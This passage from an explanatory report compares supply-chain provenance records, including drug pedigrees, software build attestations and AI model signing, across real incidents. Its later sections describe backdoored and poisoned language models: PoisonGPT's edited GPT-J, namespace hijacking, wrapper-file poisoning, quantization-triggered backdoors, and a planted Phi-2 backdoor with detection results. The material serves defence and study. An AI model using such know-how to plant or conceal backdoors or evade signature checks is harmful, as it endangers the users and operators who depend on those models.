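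Better forgeries named an authorised distributor as the first buyer. Gilead exposed these by comparing the lot numbers with its own sales records, which showed that it had never sold those lots to the named distributor. It also asked the distributors, and one had never heard of Safe Chain or of the firm that had supposedly resold the drugs to Safe Chain. BioSpace's *Gilead Alleges $250 Million of Counterfeit HIV Drugs Were Sold* reports that AmerisourceBergen, a large distributor named on other false papers, used its transaction data to confirm that the bottles had never passed through its facilities.

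A forger could also add a licensed firm to the chain. According to Gilead, Safe Chain's circle paid a licensed Texas wholesaler, Mr. Unlimited, up to $1,500 per order to pose as a buyer and seller of drugs that came from an unlicensed supplier. Safe Chain listed the payment on its purchase orders as a "pass through fee". A pharmacist who looked up Mr. Unlimited in the FDA's database would have found a registered company.

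### What the false papers revealed

Patients and pharmacists discovered the fraud by finding the wrong tablets, and laboratory tests confirmed it. In one instance, though, the paperwork alone was enough to reveal it. On 5 October 2020, Safe Chain asked Gilead to verify the expiry date on a bottle of Biktarvy and sent a pedigree for it. Four days later, Gilead replied that the sales history was wrong and that Safe Chain should quarantine the drugs and report them to the FDA. Gilead says Safe Chain ignored this and kept buying from the same supplier.

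Gilead could recognise a false pedigree without examining the bottle by checking the papers against its sales records, as long as somebody sent it the papers. Pharmacies had no routine way to make this check because they did not have those records.

The papers also helped Gilead find the people behind the fraud, but slowly. Gilead asked for the pedigree of the August 2020 bottle at least five times, and Safe Chain did not produce it until February 2021. During roughly that period, Safe Chain bought over 8,000 more bottles from the same supplier for more than $20 million. The law's one-day deadline applies to requests from federal and state officials, so it did not cover requests from Gilead, a private company.

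Gilead compared the pedigree it received for another bottle with the copy Safe Chain had sent to the pharmacy, The Medicine Shoppe, and found that they did not match. The pharmacy's copy showed Gilead selling directly to an unauthorised firm, while Gilead's copy added an authorised distributor between them. The computer files showed that Safe Chain had created the pharmacy's version on 8 January 2021, the day of the sale, and Gilead's version on 19 February, three days before sending it to Gilead.

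Gilead could prove the change because the pharmacy had kept its own copy. The same pharmacy's files later revealed a supplier that Safe Chain had refused to name. Even a false pedigree can help an investigator if some of the firms on it are real, because those firms can be questioned, searched or sued.

Gilead first warned the public on 5 August 2021, almost a year after the first complaint. Gilead (2022) announced that by January 2022 it had seized thousands of bottles with counterfeit supply chain papers at 17 locations in eight states. The company put the total sold at 85,247 bottles over two years, according to pharmaphorum's *Gilead takes legal action against counterfeit HIV drug network*.

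Many of these bottles may have contained real Gilead tablets, but a federal judge ruled in July 2023 that this was no defence, because genuine medicine with a falsified pedigree counts as counterfeit (Buntz, 2023, *Gilead wins ruling in battle against alleged counterfeiters in HIV drug case*). The reasoning makes sense for patients, because nobody can tell how a bottle from the street has been stored or whether someone has opened it. In May 2026 Gilead sued several more New York pharmacies (Weld, 2026, *Gilead Accuses Pharmacies Of Selling Counterfeit HIV Drugs*).

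### Would serial numbers have caught them?

Package-level records would have made some of these forgeries harder, because a pharmacist could detect a made-up serial number by checking it with the manufacturer. But the refilled bottles were genuine containers, and if they still had their original barcodes, the manufacturer would have recognised the numbers.

The European Union's check works better against this trick. Since February 2019, manufacturers have had to load the serial number of nearly every prescription pack into a shared database. The pharmacist scans the pack when dispensing it, and the system marks the number as used. Scanning a second pack with the same number sets off an alert.

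This worked in October 2023, when fake pens of the diabetes drug Ozempic reached wholesalers in the EU and the United Kingdom. The pens had German labels, and the counterfeiters had copied batch and serial numbers from genuine packs. According to the European Medicines Agency, scans showed that the numbers were inactive, which alerted the wholesalers. The record helped to detect the counterfeits without anyone having to inject the contents.

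The European system also produces many false alerts. Most alerts in its early years came from mistakes, such as a manufacturer failing to upload its data, a badly configured scanner garbling the code, or a pharmacist scanning the same pack twice. When fakes are rare, even a low error rate can produce far more false alerts than real ones. Suppose, for illustration, that one pack in a million is fake and that one genuine pack in 2,000 sets off an alert by mistake. A system that caught every fake would still raise about 500 false alerts for each real one. Pharmacists would soon assume that an alert meant a computer problem, much as programmers learn to ignore vulnerability scanners that are usually wrong.

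American regulators have used the same numbers to help people identify counterfeits. In December 2023 the FDA warned of counterfeit Ozempic in the US supply chain and published the lot number and serial number that identified it. In April 2025 it issued another warning, with a lot number and the opening digits of the serial numbers. If a counterfeiter copies a real lot number, serial numbers let pharmacies pick out the fakes without throwing away genuine pens from the same lot.

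These warnings came after somebody had found the counterfeits, so they show that serial numbers helped identify the affected packages. They don't show how much time the numbers saved, because the FDA didn't report how long pharmacies took to search their stock or how long the search would have taken with the lot number alone.

### Demonstrations and real recalls

Much of the evidence for faster tracing comes from exercises. In 2019 the FDA accepted 20 pilot projects in which companies tried out barcodes, shared databases and other tracing methods. Pilots like these can show that systems can exchange data, but the firms volunteer and know they are being tested, and a wholesaler with something to hide is unlikely to sign up.

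The HHS OIG tracing exercise was more realistic because HHS OIG staff chose the pharmacies and asked for papers from real sales, but the study gives no figures for how long the tracing took. In interviews in 2016 and 2017, 38 of the 40 pharmacies told HHS OIG that they could produce their records within two business days, but no official had ever asked any of them to.

Gilead took four days to identify a false pedigree that Safe Chain sent voluntarily, and about six months to obtain one that Safe Chain wanted to hide. Better software would have done little to shorten the second delay, because Safe Chain had the pedigree and refused to send it.

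No published study seems to have measured how much serial numbers speed up an actual recall. The benefit probably depends on the type of recall. If a factory has contaminated an entire lot, all the packages in it have to come back, and the lot number already identifies them. Serial numbers matter more when only some packages in a lot are bad, as with counterfeits or a stolen shipment.

Researchers could use the staggered American deadlines to test this. Pharmacy companies with more than 25 pharmacists and technicians have had to follow the package-level rules since November 2025, unless they have their own waivers, while those with 25 or fewer are exempt until November 2027. Companies just above and just below the cutoff should otherwise be fairly similar. During the next recall of individual packages, researchers could compare how long each of these groups takes to find the packages and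 how many it misses. They would have to check that the exempt pharmacies had not adopted the new systems early, as the FDA has encouraged them to do.

### The contaminated heparin

Safe Chain's customers could have avoided the counterfeits by buying only from Gilead's authorised distributors. The same precaution would not have protected hospitals that bought heparin in late 2007. Heparin is a blood thinner made from pig intestines, and dialysis clinics use it to stop blood from clotting in their machines. Baxter, one of the main American suppliers, was selling genuine vials through its normal channels, but some of them contained an adulterated ingredient.

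Doctors were the first to notice the harm, when several dialysis patients at a children's hospital in St. Louis had sudden allergic-type reactions. In January 2008 the state health department alerted the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which found similar cases elsewhere, compared what the patients had received and identified Baxter's heparin as the likely cause. Regulators eventually received reports of dozens of deaths after such reactions, though they could not establish that the heparin had caused each one.

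Chemists took until March to identify the contaminant as oversulfated chondroitin sulfate, a cheap substance that behaves so much like heparin that it passed the standard quality tests of the time. They found it with nuclear magnetic resonance, which reveals the structure of molecules. Somebody had probably added it to stretch a scarce and expensive ingredient.

Baxter did not know at first how far the contamination had spread. It recalled nine lots of heparin in January and nearly all its remaining heparin vials at the end of February. Lot numbers helped the company find the vials it had decided to recall and pull them from hospitals, but they didn't show which other lots were contaminated. Once chemists had a reliable test, regulators and manufacturers could check stocks directly, and they found contaminated heparin in 11 countries.

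Investigators used purchasing records to trace the ingredient to a plant in Changzhou, China. The FDA had never inspected the plant because officials had confused it with another that had a similar name. The Changzhou plant had bought raw heparin through middlemen who collected it from many small workshops. Records at that end of the chain were poor, and nobody has publicly established who added the contaminant.

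The DSCSA came five years later, but it would not have closed this gap, because it covers only finished medicines and its ownership records begin with the manufacturer of the finished drug. An AI developer who trains on poisoned data from a legitimate source is in a similar position to Baxter, because its records accurately show where its model went but begin after the data was poisoned.

A pedigree for the heparin could have accurately recorded a series of authorised owners even though the vials were dangerous. The false Gilead pedigrees weren't reliable evidence even of authorised ownership, which had to be checked against the manufacturer's sales records. For the 37 drugs that HHS OIG traced successfully, the buyers and sellers agreed on who had owned them. Investigators could establish this without opening any packages, so they learned nothing about the contents.

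## Signed build records in three software attacks

Build attestations link a finished file to the source code and the job that built it, which can help expose a mismatch like the one between the XZ Utils source code and its packaged releases. In the best-known precedent, intruders inserted malicious code into an update while SolarWinds, an American company, was building it, so in 2020 the company sent customers a backdoored update under its own valid signature.

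### How a build attestation works

Many open-source projects keep their code on GitHub and make releases with its automated build service, GitHub Actions. The service follows steps listed in a file called a workflow, such as fetching the source, running tests, packaging the result and uploading it to a registry. JavaScript developers mostly download packages from a registry called npm, and Python developers from PyPI.

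GitHub can give a release job a short-lived identity token that confirms which project and workflow the job belongs to. The job presents this token to Sigstore, a free service for signing open-source software, and gets a signing certificate that expires within minutes. The job then signs a statement that lists the source repository, the workflow, the run and the hash of the finished file. Sigstore records the signature in Rekor, a searchable public log that cannot be edited without detection. SLSA, an industry framework for supply-chain security, defines what the statement should contain and sets levels of assurance for the build.

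Martin-Jones explains in *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support* that PyPI accepts two kinds of attestation. A SLSA attestation includes the exact commit, or saved version of the source, that the job used. A simpler "publish" attestation shows only which workflow uploaded the release.

If the signature is valid and the hash matches, the downloaded file is the one the named job signed. The same is true of the model files that some AI developers now sign with Sigstore.

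Trusted publishing uses the same identity tokens to decide who may upload a package. Projects used to rely on a long-lived upload token, in effect a password, which a thief could use from anywhere. With trusted publishing, the registry instead accepts uploads from a named workflow. When npm made this available to everyone, GitHub promised credentials that "cannot be exfiltrated or reused" in *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available* (2025). A package can have attestations without trusted publishing, and a project's old upload token may keep working after the project switches.

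### Ultralytics

Ultralytics makes a popular AI library for recognising objects in images. In December 2024 an attacker published four malicious versions of the library on PyPI. These versions, released in two waves, ran a cryptocurrency miner on users' machines. PyPI had introduced attestations a few weeks earlier.

The releases in the first wave had valid attestations. According to PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis*, these showed that the releases had come through the project's normal workflow and that nobody had uploaded them with a stolen token. The malicious code must therefore have been in the source repository or entered during the build. Investigators later found that the attacker had tampered with a cache of files that the build service keeps between jobs to save time.

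Attackers uploaded the second wave with an old token that the project had not revoked, probably left over from before it adopted trusted publishing. These releases had no attestations and no matching activity in the source repository. PyPI says this made the second wave detectable, but installers did not yet check for attestations, so anyone who requested the newest version would still have received the malware.

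### Axios

Axios is a JavaScript library for making web requests, with about 100 million downloads a week. On 31 March 2026 an attacker who had taken over the npm account of its lead maintainer, Jason Saayman, published malicious releases on both its current branch (1.14.1) and its older one (0.30.4). The attacker left the Axios code unchanged and added a dependency that installed a program for controlling the victim's computer.

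Datadog Security Labs' *Compromised axios npm package delivers cross-platform RAT* (2026) gives a timeline of the attack. Version 1.14.1 appeared at 00:21 UTC. By 01:38 another maintainer was trying to warn users, but he had fewer permissions than the hijacked account and could not revoke its access. Ashish Kurmi of the security company StepSecurity reported the attack on GitHub at 02:19 and 02:32, and the attacker deleted both reports. Kurmi's third report, at 03:00, stayed up. npm disabled the malicious dependency at 03:25 and removed the two Axios versions about 15 minutes later.

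The registry held evidence of the attack from the start. SafeDep's *axios Compromised* compared version 1.14.1 with 1.14.0, released four days earlier. GitHub Actions had published 1.14.0 with a SLSA attestation. Version 1.14.1 had no attestation and no matching release on GitHub. It was published directly from Saayman's account, whose email address had changed. SafeDep concluded that these signs "told the whole story before any code analysis was needed". That is true in hindsight, but nobody seems to have discovered the attack that way.

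### Was a missing attestation unusual for Axios?

The missing attestation would have meant little if Axios often released versions without one. Reports disagree on whether it did. TrendAI's *Axios npm package compromised* states that every legitimate 1.x release came through trusted publishing, and VentureBeat (2026) gives much the same account. But in *Supply Chain Attack on Axios Pulls Malicious Dependency from npm*, Willison (2026) notes that Axios still had an open request to adopt trusted publishing, and suspects that a long-lived token had leaked.

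The npm registry's record shows that Axios 1.14.0 used trusted publishing. But TrendAI overstates this by saying "every", because npm made trusted publishing generally available only in July 2025, nearly three years after Axios 1.0.

According to a changelog entry from after the attack, Axios switched to trusted publishing and removed its long-lived token, but 1.14.0 had already used trusted publishing. npm's *Trusted publishers* states that npm's software tries trusted publishing first and falls back on a token if that fails, so Axios could have been using trusted publishing in March while its workflow still contained the old token. Some of the disagreement comes from treating attestations and trusted publishing as the same thing. A Hacker News commenter complained that npm displayed Axios versions with verified provenance even though the project did not use trusted publishing.

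In the older 0.x branch, however, Saayman had published the last good version, 0.30.3, from his own account. According to the release notes in *npm axios 0.31.0*, the branch gained trusted publishing and attestations only with version 0.31.0, which came out after the attack.

The missing attestation was therefore a warning sign for 1.14.1 but not for 0.30.4. The latest 1.x release before it had an attestation, which was enough to make the change suspicious, although nobody seems to have published a version-by-version list showing how long the branch had carried attestations without a break. Axios now asks users to treat a missing attestation on any recent version as a possible attack.

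Users can't apply that rule to every package. About half of the 27 most-downloaded packages on npm don't use trusted publishing, according to Commit's *Half of npm's Top Packages Don't Use Trusted Publishing*.

### TanStack

TanStack is a family of JavaScript libraries for building websites. On 11 May 2026 an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages in about six minutes, all with valid attestations. The malware stole passwords and keys, and used them to infect other projects' packages. SafeDep's *Mass Supply Chain Attack Hits TanStack, Mistral AI npm and PyPI Packages* lists AI software among the victims, including libraries from the French developer Mistral and from Guardrails AI.

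Tanner Linsley of TanStack published an account the same day, and traeai's *Postmortem* reproduces it. The attacker had proposed a change to the code, and an automated check ran the attacker's program before anyone had approved it. The program left altered files in a cache that the project's release jobs also used. Nearly eight hours later, a maintainer merged an unrelated fix, and the release job loaded the altered files. The malware took the job's identity token from memory and uploaded its own packages to npm.

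GitHub had promised that nobody could extract such a credential. After the Ultralytics attack 17 months earlier, PyPI had warned publishers not to share caches with release jobs.

The attestations correctly named TanStack's repository, its release workflow, its main branch and the run in question, as Snyk's *TanStack npm packages compromised* (2026) points out. *TeamPCP's Mini Shai-Hulud Is Back* (Kurmi, 2026) explains that the malware could request the signatures itself because it had the job's identity.

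But the packages contained files that the project's source code could not have produced. Kurmi compared a clean version of one package with a malicious one. The malicious version had 124 files instead of 101 and was 3.7 times as large, mostly because of one huge program that was not in the package's list of contents.

### How researchers caught it

Linsley writes that an outside researcher detected the attack within about 20 minutes. His timeline suggests it took slightly longer, with the first public report at about 19:50, half an hour after the first uploads. He credits Kurmi in his summary, but he also credits a GitHub user called carlini, who wrote that first report, which described the malicious dependency and listed 14 of the 42 packages.

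Kurmi says that StepSecurity's AI Package Analyst, an automated detection tool, found the attack. Other scanners also detected it. According to Snyk, automated analysis of the packages' behaviour flagged all 84 versions within six minutes of publication, before any person had looked at them. Linsley doesn't say how carlini noticed.

The scanners found the malware by examining the packages' contents. An attestation check would have passed all 84. TanStack had no alarm of its own. Linsley thinks it was lucky that the malware broke the project's tests, which made the attack easier to spot, and he believes a more careful attacker could have gone unnoticed for hours longer.

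Snyk calls the TanStack attack the first documented case of a malicious npm package with valid SLSA provenance, and says no earlier supply-chain attack had achieved valid provenance. The broader claim is wrong, because the Ultralytics releases on PyPI had valid attestations in 2024. The claim about npm is also doubtful. In April 2026 an attacker compromised an npm package from the password manager Bitwarden. According to Borecraft (2026), the researcher Adnan Khan called this the first known compromise of a package using npm's trusted publishing. An anonymous account, *Bitwarden CLI was malicious on npm for 93 minutes*, reports that the package had valid provenance, though Bitwarden does not appear to have confirmed this. Kurmi's narrower claim, that TanStack was the first npm worm to produce validly attested packages, may well be right.

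In a similar attack weeks later, on 1 June, someone used a Red Hat employee's GitHub account to publish at least 32 malicious packages with valid attestations, according to Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks.

### Where the attestations helped

Whether users could have detected these attacks by checking attestations depended on whether the attacker bypassed the build service. In the Axios attack and the second Ultralytics wave, the malicious releases bypassed it and so lacked attestations, which a user could in principle have noticed. In the TanStack attack and the first Ultralytics wave, the releases went through the build service and carried valid attestations, which would have reassured anyone who checked. There is no good evidence that an attestation, or the lack of one, raised the first alarm in any of these attacks.

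Scoping the attack meant finding the bad releases and then the computers that had installed them. TanStack's team scanned all 295 of its packages and had a full list of bad releases by about 21:00, about 70 minutes after the first report. Using the attestations might have been faster. Each one identifies the run that produced it, so once the team knew which two runs the attacker had hijacked, it could have looked up every package signed in those runs. Linsley doesn't mention doing this. The lookup would have missed infections in other projects. Snyk counts 169 infected packages in total, including TanStack's.

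Attestations did not help find the affected computers, because they record where a package came from, not where it was installed. After the Axios attack, Wright, in *Axios NPM Supply Chain Compromise*, told developers to search their lock files for the two bad version numbers, and Datadog Security Labs gave its customers a query for their software inventories. An SBOM makes this kind of search possible. Investigators needed activity logs to find out what the attacker had done inside a victim's systems. Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* describes how the company gave outside investigators access to its logs for an inquiry that began on 1 June, three weeks after the attack.

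The attestations were most useful for tracing the attacks to their source. They let the Ultralytics investigators rule out a stolen token for the first wave, which left the source code and the build as possible points of compromise. For TanStack, they pointed to the exact run. Its logs showed that the tests had failed and the job had skipped its normal publishing step, so something else must have uploaded the packages. The team had identified the tampered cache by 21:30, but nobody has measured how much of that speed was due to the attestations.

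The Axios attack had no attestation to follow. Ordinary registry data identified Saayman's account, but only his own investigation explained how the attacker got in. Techzine's *Axios supply chain attack victim posts postmortem to prevent a repeat* reports that he described an elaborate deception by a North Korean group.

Three cases are too few to measure how much attestations help, and they include only attacks that succeeded. Trusted publishing may have prevented many others by leaving no upload token to steal, but prevented attacks don't get postmortems. The cases also don't provide a false-alarm rate, which depends on how often honest maintainers publish without an attestation. In all three, the malware was conspicuous enough for people to notice it quickly. A quieter backdoor with a valid attestation could still be undetected in a registry.

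### The defenders' reply, and stricter checks

Defenders of provenance reply that it was never meant to guarantee safe code. Axios tells its users that a valid attestation proves its GitHub workflow built the package from a known commit and nobody has changed the package since, but not that the code is free of bugs. Kurmi makes a similar point about TanStack, where the attestations correctly identified the build process but couldn't show whether it was behaving as intended.

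This defence of the signatures is fair, but it understates how they can mislead users. A user who reads that a package was built from a certain commit will assume that its contents came from that commit, and in the TanStack attack they did not.

Kurmi and Snyk both describe the TanStack attestations as SLSA Build Level 3. That level requires the build service to stop one job from planting files in another job's cache, and to keep signing secrets out of reach of the build's own steps. TanStack's release process failed both requirements, so the packages were labeled Level 3 even though the process did not qualify. The attestations would have been stronger evidence if somebody had checked that the build met the standard.

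The simplest stricter check is to reject a release with weaker evidence than earlier ones had. The package installer pnpm has a setting for this, described in its *Mitigating supply chain attacks*. That setting would have blocked Axios 1.14.1, and a similar one for Python could have blocked the second Ultralytics wave. The check also raises false alarms. *Trust policy downgrades*, a guide to the installer aube, lists several innocent causes, such as a maintainer publishing an old branch by hand. Axios published 0.30.3 this way, so a tool that compared it with the attested 1.x releases could have rejected this good version as well as the bad one.

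TanStack's malicious releases had the same kind of evidence as its good ones, and they came from the right workflow on the right branch. Snyk advises projects to accept uploads only from a specific workflow and branch, which wouldn't have stopped these releases but might have helped Red Hat, where the attacker used commits that had bypassed review. For TanStack, a registry could instead have checked whether the job's publishing step had run, and Linsley suggests something similar.

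A second, independent build would have been an even stronger check. If another service had built the packages from the named commit with a clean cache, its packages would not have contained the extra files, and comparing the two builds would have revealed them. The same comparison could have exposed the first wave of the Ultralytics attack. It would not have helped with the Red Hat packages if the malicious code was in the commits.

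Waiting to install a new release takes less work than rebuilding it. By default, pnpm now does not install any version less than a day old. This delay would have protected its users from the malicious Axios and TanStack releases, which scanners and researchers found within hours. It would not have stopped the XZ Utils backdoor, which Andres Freund found about five weeks after the first release that contained it.

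Projects can also require a person to approve each release. According to *npm axios 1.17.0* (2026), Axios moved in June to staged publishing, which lets a maintainer review an upload before it becomes public. An approval step would probably have stopped the TanStack uploads, since no maintainer had asked for them. It would have been less effective against the Axios attacker, who controlled the lead maintainer's account and might have been able to approve the release.

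## Hashes and signatures: detecting weights changed after release

A model signature supports the claim that a named publisher approved these exact files. This is a narrower claim than that of a build attestation, which describes how a file was made. Users can detect weights altered after release by checking the signature, as long as they know whose it should be.

### How model signing works

A model usually arrives as a folder of large weight files, a tokenizer, a configuration file and documentation. The publisher could sign each file separately, but Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) points out that people could then mix signed files that were never meant to work together. The OpenSSF Model Signing specification (OMS), from the Open Source Security Foundation, treats the folder as a unit.

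*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the format. The publisher's software computes a hash of every file and lists the hashes in a manifest. It then signs the manifest with a private key or a short-lived Sigstore certificate tied to an account, and saves the result in a small separate file, leaving the model files unchanged.

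The user's software first checks that the expected publisher signed the manifest. It then hashes the downloaded files and compares the results with the hashes listed in the manifest. It should do both before loading the model, because files in some model formats can run code when a program opens them.

### One altered weight

Suppose a model has three weights: 12, 7 and 30. A toy hash multiplies them by 1, 2 and 3, adds the results, and takes the remainder after dividing by 97. The sum is 12 + 14 + 90 = 116, so the hash is 19. The publisher writes 19 in the manifest and signs it.

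An attacker now changes the 7 to an 8. The user's sum is 118 and the hash is 21, so verification fails. If the attacker also changes the manifest to 21, the hashes match, but the signature is no longer valid because the publisher signed a manifest containing 19.

This toy hash is easy to defeat. If the attacker also lowers the first weight from 12 to 10, the sum is 10 + 16 + 90 = 116 and the hash is 19 again. Real signing tools use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash.

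Engineers have tested this on real models. Red Hat signed a copy of IBM's Granite 3.2 model, deleted its configuration file, and got an error when it verified the folder again. In *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond*, Nathanson, Lee and colleagues (2025) altered a single byte in one weight file of a quantized gpt-oss-20b, and their software would not load it. Each was a single trial, but a hash check gives the same result every time, so more trials would add little.

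### An outsider swaps a file

If someone breaks into a download site and replaces a weight file, the new file will fail signature verification. A hash without a signature is weaker. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) notes that a hash from the same untrusted source as the model shows only that the two match, and that an attacker who can replace one can probably replace both.

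The attacker can't forge the publisher's signature but may be able to avoid the check. They could delete the signature and hope the user accepts unsigned models, or sign the altered model from their own account, which produces a valid signature by the wrong person. The OMS tool therefore asks users of Sigstore signatures to specify whose signature they expect, and users need to learn that name from somewhere the attacker doesn't control.

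An attacker could also offer an old release with a known flaw, along with its original signature. Verification would pass because the files are unchanged.

### Impostors and abandoned names

An attacker can publish altered weights on a lookalike page without changing the real model's page. In 2023 the French company Mithril Security demonstrated this with PoisonGPT, a version of GPT-J-6B edited to name Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the Moon. GPT-J-6B is an open model from the research group EleutherAI, and Mithril uploaded the edited version to Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", without the "h". On a standard test about toxic language, the edited model's accuracy differed from the original's by only 0.1%.

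A signature by "EleuterAI" would have been valid, so verification would have failed only for users who checked for EleutherAI's signature. Developers were not yet routinely signing models. A user who had the hash of the genuine file could have seen that this one was different.

Criminals used a similar disguise in May 2026. The Hacker News (2026) reports that a fake copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a model that removes personal information from text, appeared on Hugging Face with a model card copied almost word for word. It came with a loader program that installed password-stealing malware on Windows computers. Fadilpašić's *A fake OpenAI repository has taken top spot on Hugging Face* reports that it reached 244,000 downloads before its removal, though Glitchwire says HiddenLayer, the security company that found it, suspected the figure was artificially inflated. Checking only the weights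 would have missed the malware, because it was in the loader.

A correctly spelled model name can still lead to an attacker's upload. Hugging Face identifies a model by its author and model name, and if the author deletes the account, anyone can register the author's name again. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025) describes a test of this attack on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, which both still offered models whose authors had left Hugging Face. For one such model on each platform, the researchers registered the author's old name and uploaded a replacement containing remote-access code. When they deployed the models, both platforms fetched the replacements, and the code gave the researchers access to the computing environments that ran them.

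They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to models whose author names were free to register. Some of these projects still worked normally. When an author transfers a model to a new owner, Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one. If the old account is later deleted and an attacker registers its name, the redirect stops and users get the attacker's model, possibly without ever seeing an error.

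Saraf and Balassiano reported the problem to Google in February 2025. Google now scans daily for models whose authors have disappeared and blocks their deployment, but in September 2025 the researchers wrote that the wider risk remained. Established organisations don't always hold their own names either. Kastner (2025), in *Anyone know who as claimed the Debian organization on HF?*, asked whether the Debian account on Hugging Face belonged to Debian, the Linux project. Hugging Face later transferred the name to the project.

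Saraf and Balassiano recommend "pinning", which means requesting an exact saved version of a model as well as its name. Hugging Face derives the version's identifier from the repository's contents and history, so an impostor's new repository won't contain that identifier, and the download will fail. Pinning doesn't require a signature, but users have to decide again whether to trust each update. With signatures, they can check that each update comes from the same publisher.

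### Stolen keys and dishonest publishers

A thief who has the publisher's signing key can sign an altered model, and it will pass verification. A thief who has taken over only the publisher's Hugging Face account can upload an altered model but can't sign it, so users who require a valid signature are still protected. Publishers should keep access to the signing key separate from access to the account. IBM tells users of its Granite models to check for a signature by granite.preview@ibm.com, so anyone who could log in as that address could presumably sign an altered model that passes.

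Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) advises publishers to watch Sigstore's public log for signatures they didn't make. However, a thief who copies an ordinary private key can sign without leaving an entry in the log. A bad signature would also be harder to recognise if the publisher's own hijacked release job had made it, as happened to TanStack.

Verification also passes if the publisher is dishonest, or signs a model in good faith that already has a backdoor. Google (2025) likewise bases the guarantee on the assumption that the training infrastructure is trustworthy. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, leaves users to decide whom to trust. The basic integrity claim in its *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026) is only that a model has a certain hash and that a particular party vouches for this.

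### Files outside the signature

By default, the OMS tool hashes everything in the model's folder except files that belong to Git, the version-control system. Publishers can exclude other files, and Sigstore's *Releases* describes an option that lets users ignore files missing from the manifest. That option is convenient if the folder contains stray notes, but with it on, a malicious program added to the folder wouldn't cause verification to fail.

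An application may also use files that were never in the signed folder, such as its own prompt template or code for formatting the model's replies. If the developer's template is in the folder, verification can detect changes to it, but doesn't check a different template that the application uses instead.

In *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) tested this gap on 15 language and vision models. They left the models unchanged and altered two accompanying files: a "wrapper" program that handles prompts and replies, and a settings file it reads. The hidden behaviour, a harmless banner added to the model's answer, appeared only if both files met certain conditions, which made it harder to find by inspecting either file alone.

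In the main test, on five of the models, the banner got through 91% to 100% of the time with no defence and 75% to 82% of the time when the signature covered the model but not the two altered files. Signing probably didn't cause the drop, because a signature can't block a file it doesn't cover. Arif and colleagues attribute such variation to the way that software displays, reads and filters the answers.

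The change barely affected scores on ordinary benchmarks. Accuracy on a film-review sentiment test, for instance, fell from 91.3% to 90.8%. The wrapper altered the text after the model had finished, so the underlying answers were mostly intact. For the same reason, the choice of model hardly matters, so testing 15 models provides little more evidence than testing one or two would. The set-up also needed a secret value on the machine running the wrapper, which an outsider might struggle to put there.

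According to the paper, signing the wrapper and settings along with the model blocks the attack because the altered files no longer match the manifest. But this works only if the original developer signed the whole bundle and the user checks for that developer's signature, since the attacker republishes the bundle and could sign it under another name.

If a company downloads a signed model and adds someone else's adapter, the model still passes verification, but its signature doesn't cover the adapter or how the two behave together. Merging the adapter into the weights makes verification fail, even if nobody has done anything wrong.

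A quantized copy also won't match the original signature, whether or not it was sabotaged. Whoever made the copy can sign it, but then the user has to trust that person. It is safer for users to download the original, verify it, and quantize it themselves.

Even this doesn't protect against a malicious publisher. In 2024 researchers at ETH Zurich built models that behaved normally at full precision and misbehaved after ordinary quantization. Quantization, which rounds the weights, can also damage a backdoor by accident. Tanveer tested three edited models that produced their planted text when triggered. After simulated rounding to 8 bits, none produced it in full. Tanveer didn't test the quantized formats people actually use, or an attacker who planned for the rounding.

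### Who signs and who checks

NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* states that since March 2025 the company has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC Catalog. The catalog includes NVIDIA's packaged versions of other companies' models, such as Meta's Llama 3.1. A signature on one of these shows that NVIDIA published the files, not that the original developer did.

NVIDIA's software compares hashes automatically when it downloads a model, but users have to verify the signature themselves. According to NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification*, they must identify the right version, download the model, its signature and NVIDIA's certificate, and then run a separate tool. Users who follow the instructions download all three files from NVIDIA's catalog service. An intruder who controlled that service could replace all three, so it would be safer to keep a copy of the certificate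 from an earlier download or get it through another channel.

IBM also signs Granite models but calls the feature experimental. Google helped develop the signing software, and HiddenLayer, a partner in the project, says Google's model hub Kaggle is adopting the standard. Hugging Face lets publishers sign individual changes to a repository, which is different from the hub signing and checking whole models. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the 2025 post that launched the signing tool, only proposes signing and checking models at upload on Kaggle and Hugging Face.

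Signatures are more likely to be checked if software does it automatically. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* introduces a tool that verifies models in Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many machines. No one seems to have published figures on how many users verify the models they download. Without such figures, the number of signed models is a poor measure of how many people signing protects.

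### Comparing weights with a trusted copy

A failed check shows that a file differs from the original, but not how. An investigator with a trusted copy of the original can subtract one set of weights from the other to see exactly what changed.

Tanveer's work on Phi-2, a small Microsoft language model, shows how much this can help. Tanveer planted a backdoor that made the model produce a fixed marker word by changing roughly 5,600 of its 2.78 billion weights, or about 0.0002%. On eight ordinary prompts, the altered model's first choice for the next piece of text matched the original's at every point tested, so someone who only tried out the model could easily have missed the change.

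But comparing the weights with the originals made the change obvious. Tanveer measured how much each row of weights had changed and flagged any row whose change was more than three standard deviations above the average. The largest change was 226 standard deviations above the average.

Such comparisons are less useful for models that are supposed to differ from the original. Tanveer also compared a model fine-tuned on poisoned data with one fine-tuned honestly. The most extreme rows scored 14.6 and 14.1, and both models had changes in 196 blocks of weights. Any difference is suspicious in a file presented as an exact copy, but if the publisher presents it as a fine-tune, the investigator has to work out what the differences do.

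The reference copy also has to be clean. If the backdoor was already in the developer's release, subtracting one copy's weights from another's gives zero everywhere. For a quantized model, an investigator may be able to verify the original, repeat the conversion, and compare the results, but only if the conversion software and settings were recorded.

### Inspecting a model blind

Without a reference copy, an investigator has to look for signs of a backdoor in the suspect model alone. Tanveer built a scanner that tries rare and special pieces of text as possible triggers, looks for unusual activity inside the model, and searches the outputs for suspicious requests, such as to run a program or download a file. It labels the model "backdoored", "suspicious" or "clean".

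Tanveer reports results for 22 model files.

| Actual state | Labelled backdoored | Labelled suspicious | Labelled clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored (5) | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Clean (17) | 0 | 17 | 0 |

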